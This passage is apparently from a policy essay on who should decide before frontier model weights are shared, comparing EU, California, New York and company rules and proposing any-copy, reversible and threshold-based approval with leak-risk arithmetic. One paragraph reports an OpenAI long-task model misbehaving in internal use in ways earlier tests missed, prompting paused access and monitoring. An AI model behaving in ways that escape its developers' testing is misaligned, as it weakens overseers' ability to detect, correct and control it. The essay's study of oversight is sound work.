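Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission, most of them have signed its voluntary code of practice (European Commission, 2025). Under the code, each company decides for itself whether a model's risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The company also sends the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a report explaining its decision and whether outsiders had any input, but it does not have to wait for approval.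 In some cases, it can send the full report up to 15 business days late. By then, a model that leaked as fast as LLaMA would have been public for about two weeks.

The code also requires companies to keep weights secure until they are publicly available or securely deleted. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The code's security commitment does not specify whether leaked weights count as public. If they do, a leak at one company could exempt other companies' less capable models.

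The AI Act also allows the Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page. The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3 percent limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

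Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls recall the most extreme of these measures, and the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. The threat of a fine would give a company good reason to make its partners delete their copies, but the company still could not retrieve copies from strangers.

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a leading model. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the law, which defines "deploy" to include letting a third party copy the model, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could therefore argue that it need not publish a report before giving weights to hundreds of laboratories for research.

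Large developers must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. But a theft or leak of weights counts as a reportable incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a leak like LLaMA's, with no known injuries, would not qualify. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed several kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

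New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 would have required reports of any theft or accidental release of weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even before anyone was hurt.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Conner reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Because the government has not published the framework, it is unclear whether giving weights to a partner would count as a release.

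Companies' own safety frameworks leave the decision to the company. Zhang describes them as if-then commitments, under which the company adds safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a set threshold of capability. It might limit the model to verified users, or withhold it from the public altogether, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Toh and Jain observe that such frameworks, like the laws, cover what developers must do as models become more capable but contain little about who else may have those models.

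| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it means for a gated copy | Joint decision required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office has enforced it for general-purpose models since August | A first commercial copy can trigger the company's duties, and the Commission can request a recall | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, with most leading developers signed up | The company assesses the risk and reports to the AI Office | No |
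| California SB 53 | In force since January | Copies mainly for development or evaluation do not count as deployment | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Relies mainly on safety plans and incident reports | No |
| US voluntary framework | Unpublished | Unclear | No, since the order disclaims licensing |
| Company safety frameworks | Voluntary | The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards | No |

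Two bills in the US Congress would add powers to stop a model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Frontier Act would let the government suspend the development or use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. A developer could meet that requirement easily for a hosted model, but not for ordinary copies on other people's machines.

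### Counting any outside copy as public release

The strictest option is an any-copy rule, which requires a joint decision before anyone outside the company gets the weights. The best argument for it is that once an outsider has a copy, the developer loses technical control and can never be sure of regaining it.

The any-copy rule is also hard to evade. Calling a release "research access" doesn't avoid it, because a researcher's copy works as well as a customer's. Adding holders a few at a time doesn't avoid it either, because even the first holder needs approval and the group can cap the total when it votes.

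Developers would instead argue about who counts as an outsider. They could hire a partner's employees as contractors or set up a joint company with the partner. SB 53 treats companies under common control as affiliates, and an any-copy rule could adopt that definition but count contractors as outsiders. The rule would also need an exception for cloud companies, because many developers keep weights on rented machines.

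The rule's main weakness is that it treats sharing a model with four universities like releasing it to everyone, although the chance of a leak is very different. If sharing with the universities takes as much effort as getting permission to publish, the rule could even encourage developers to ask to publish instead.

Safety research could suffer too. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, argues that no closed-door testing can replace broad, independent auditing. If open models caught up in four months, researchers delayed by one month would also lose a quarter of the time in which their findings could give defenders a head start.

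But many researchers can work without a copy of the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests research APIs that let trusted people fine-tune a model more freely than ordinary customers can. The European Commission's code already asks companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply.

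An any-copy rule would therefore mainly delay projects that need the file itself. A deadline of, say, 20 working days would limit that delay, and a named official could decide if the group had not done so by then. Automatic approval would be riskier, because a slow group would allow access by default and could not undo it.

### Treating gated access as reversible until a leak

The most permissive option lets a developer share weights with approved holders on its own authority and requires a joint decision only before public release. This is closest to what developers do now. The developer knows who has the weights and can demand them back under contract. Many gated releases may never leak. When the group votes on publication, it can use what the holders have learned.

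Much of the advice to release models gradually concerns hosted models, so it may support this approach less than it seems to. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of companies and widening access as the developer learns more. In that first stage, the companies use a hosted API, so the developer can easily update or shut down every instance.

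In 2026, an OpenAI model built for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused access, added monitoring and then restored access for limited use. OpenAI could do this because it controlled access to the model, and it would not have had that control over copies on hundreds of university servers.

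If the group waits for a leak before getting involved, it will have nothing left to decide. It may also learn of the leak late, or never, if the copying is private.

This approach also has a serious loophole. A developer that wants to publish without a vote can approve thousands of applicants after minimal checks and wait for one of them to leak the weights. It can then truthfully say that it never decided on a public release. Regulators could fine developers who do this, but proving intent would be difficult. If they fined developers for leaks regardless of intent, careful developers might stop sharing weights with researchers.

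Waiting is reasonable for a model whose leak would do little harm, but for a dangerous model, waiting lets the least careful holder decide for everyone whether the weights get out.

### Setting a threshold

A threshold rule would require a joint decision only for riskier releases. The threshold should depend on what the model can do, how many people can open the file, and whether the developer can switch off the copies. One version would require a vote when all of the following are true:

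- People could use the model, with its safeguards removed, to do serious harm that they could not do with the best public weights.
- The developer cannot switch off every outside copy without the holder's help.
- The planned access exceeds 500 person-months, where one person who can open the file for one month counts as one.

If each person has a 0.01 percent chance of leaking the weights in a month, 500 person-months carry a risk of about 5 percent:

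1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 0.049

Both the 5 percent limit and the monthly risk are assumptions. The group should publish a fixed limit in person-months instead of asking each developer to estimate its own chance of a leak, because a developer could choose a low estimate to avoid a vote.

The limit should fall as the possible harm rises. In the earlier harm calculation, a small monthly risk of catastrophe made the expected harm of a leak 26 times as large. Keeping the expected harm of the gated release about the same would require lowering the limit from 500 person-months to 19, which two researchers with access for a year would exceed. For the most dangerous models, a threshold rule is therefore almost the same as an any-copy rule.

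Capability is the hardest part to judge. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If a developer cannot show that a model is below the danger line, the group should assume the model is above it. Similarly, under Toh and Jain's proposed access tiers, a model without adequate safety evidence can go into the next, more restricted tier until its developer provides that evidence.

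A developer should claim it can switch off a copy only if it has tested this. A contract that requires deletion would not justify the claim, but the attested hardware described earlier could, as long as nobody has broken it. According to a California Assembly analysis, an early version of SB 53 proposed by an Assembly committee would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model "under their control". The final law does not list this disclosure among the items in the published report. Even the earlier wording might have left out copies held by partners, which are the ones that matter here.

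Adding people in batches may not keep a developer below the limit, because the limit applies to all the batches combined. Suppose a developer gives 20 new people access at the start of every month. Each batch would use 240 person-months over a year, less than half the limit. But the total for all the batches would be 420 person-months after six months and 560 after seven, so the developer would pass the limit in the seventh month.

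By then, 140 people would have the weights, and the group could not recall those copies by voting. The group should therefore judge the whole plan before the developer shares the first copy, and require a new vote before any expansion beyond it. It should keep counting former holders unless someone has confirmed that they no longer have a copy. It should also count holders of different versions of the model together, or the developer could restart the count after a minor update.

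Some developers would deliberately stay just under the limit, for example by giving 41 people access for a year (492 person-months). That does little harm, since the leak risk is almost the same just above and just below the limit. A bigger problem is developers that hide some of the people who have access or understate what a model can do, so someone independent has to check who has access and what the model can do.

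### Who should have a vote

A joint decision does not have to give every participant a veto. Suppose five judges estimate the value of a release, and their errors are independent and unbiased, as in the model behind the unilateralist's curse. The table shows how often they would decide wrongly if the release's harm or benefit were as large as the typical error in one judge's estimate.

| Who has to approve | A harmful release goes ahead | A beneficial release does not |
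|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58 percent | 0.01 percent |
| At least three of the five | 3 percent | 3 percent |
| All five | 0.01 percent | 58 percent |

Majority voting prevents most harmful releases while still allowing most beneficial ones. Requiring all five to agree makes sense only if a harmful release would be far worse than losing a beneficial one, as it might be for a model that could enable a catastrophe.

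But rival developers are unlikely to be unbiased. If one of the five always votes no to hold back a competitor, the beneficial release is blocked 12 percent of the time under majority voting and every time if all five must agree.

Competition law is another reason not to let rivals vote. US and EU law restrict agreements between competitors to limit what they supply, and AI companies that jointly decide whether another company may share its model could be making such an agreement. Competitors could still contribute technical evidence while public bodies or independent experts make the decision, but the companies should not exchange customer lists or prices.

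Several proposals suggest who could make the decision. The Stanford report recommended a neutral "staged release board" that would choose which people and organisations got early access to a model. When developers choose who gets access, people can accuse them of favouritism, and auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. The board would not decide whether the developer should release the model, so it would need more authority to make the kind of joint decision discussed here.

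*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that a board could oversee individual releases, much as hospital and university committees review research on people. How well this worked would depend partly on whether the board's decisions were binding. If the board served only one company, even a binding decision would be that company's alone. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, with an international standards body to publish the criteria. Several institutes could vote together on the riskiest releases, which would make the decision joint without involving rival companies.

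Such a system could still favour large companies. Smaller developers might be unable to afford a long approval process, while established companies could keep selling hosted access without needing a vote. More than 50 companies signed an open letter in July 2026 arguing that open-weight models promote competition and give businesses more access to AI. Mark Zuckerberg, also quoted by the Center for AI Safety, wrote that the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power seems dangerous."

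This is a good reason to keep the process short, have public bodies pay for the tests, and leave ordinary models out of it. It is a weaker argument for letting developers decide alone, since they can already choose which companies get their best models. A neutral board could reserve places for smaller companies and independent researchers. But the process should not exempt developers only because they are small, since weights from a small company can do as much damage as those from a large one.

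Developers outside the agreement could also publish an equally capable model. The agreement might then provide only a few months' delay, but that could be enough for defenders to fix the most serious flaws. The agreement should stop applying to a model once equally capable weights are public, much as the EU's security commitment exempts models weaker than public ones.

Members also need to know that others are keeping to the agreement. In another open letter that July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies made a similar point about slowing AI development, asking the US government to support tools for an international effort. Private copies are harder to see than public releases, so members would have to give the deciding body confidential lists of their weight holders and let it check them.

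### Three planned releases

The choice of rule makes a large difference. Suppose a developer has a model that is much better at hacking than anything public but poses little risk of catastrophe. The developer could share the weights with four universities under contract, share them with 700 vetted institutions, or give 40 companies hosted access. Access would last a year. At each university or institution, five people could open the weights file, and each would have a 0.01 percent chance of leaking it in any given month. The developer could not switch off the copies these organizations held.

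| Planned release | Person-months with a copy | Chance that a holder leaks it | Any-copy rule | Reversible until it leaks | Threshold of 500 person-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four universities | 240 | 2.4 percent | Vote | No vote | No vote |
| 700 institutions | 42,000 | 98.5 percent | Vote | No vote | Vote |
| 40 companies, hosted | 0 | None | No vote | No vote | No vote |

The result for the four universities depends on how well they control access to the file. If each let 25 people open it, the total would rise to 1,200 person-months and the chance of a leak to 11 percent, so the threshold rule would require a vote. The contract should therefore name the people who may open the file. The estimate is also uncertain. If the risk per person were ten times as high, even the original 20 people would have a 21 percent chance of leaking the weights within a year. If the model could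 also enable a catastrophe, the limit of 19 person-months would apply and the developer would need a vote regardless.

The plan for 700 institutions is the strongest argument against waiting for a leak, because under that rule a release that is almost certain to become public would need no vote. Even if each institution gave only one person access, the chance of a leak would still be 57 percent. But most of the institutions may not need a copy. If 690 used the model on the developer's machines and the other ten each had four people with access to the weights, the total would be 480 person-months and the chance of a leak just under 5 percent.

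Giving the 40 companies access would not require a vote under any of the three rules, even if thousands of their employees used the model. Some might share their passwords, as early testers of Sora shared their access, but the developer could cut them off. Under all three plans, thieves could still take the weights from the developer. If one company insisted on a copy for five of its staff, the any-copy rule would require a vote. Under the threshold rule, the copy would count as 60 person-months and the developer could go ahead without one.

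Users with hosted access can still do lasting harm before anyone switches it off. A public body might want a say in the decision for that reason, but it would be judging what users could do before the developer noticed, not whether the weights could be recalled.

### What to establish before the first copy leaves

The US senators put some of these questions to Meta only after LLaMA had leaked. A developer should have written answers to all of them before it sends weights to anyone:

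- Which recipients need the file, and why would hosted access or a visit to the developer's premises not be enough?
- What can the model do, with its safeguards removed, that the best public weights cannot?
- Which people will be able to open the file, for how long, and how will the developer learn of any change?
- How many people will eventually have access if the release grows as planned, and what is the chance of a leak at that size?
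- Can the developer switch off each copy without the holder's help, and has it tested this?
- Who outside the company has to agree, by what date, and who decides if they miss it?
- If the weights leak, whom will the developer tell in the first hour, and what can defenders do before attackers start using them?
- At what point will public models be good enough for the restrictions to end?
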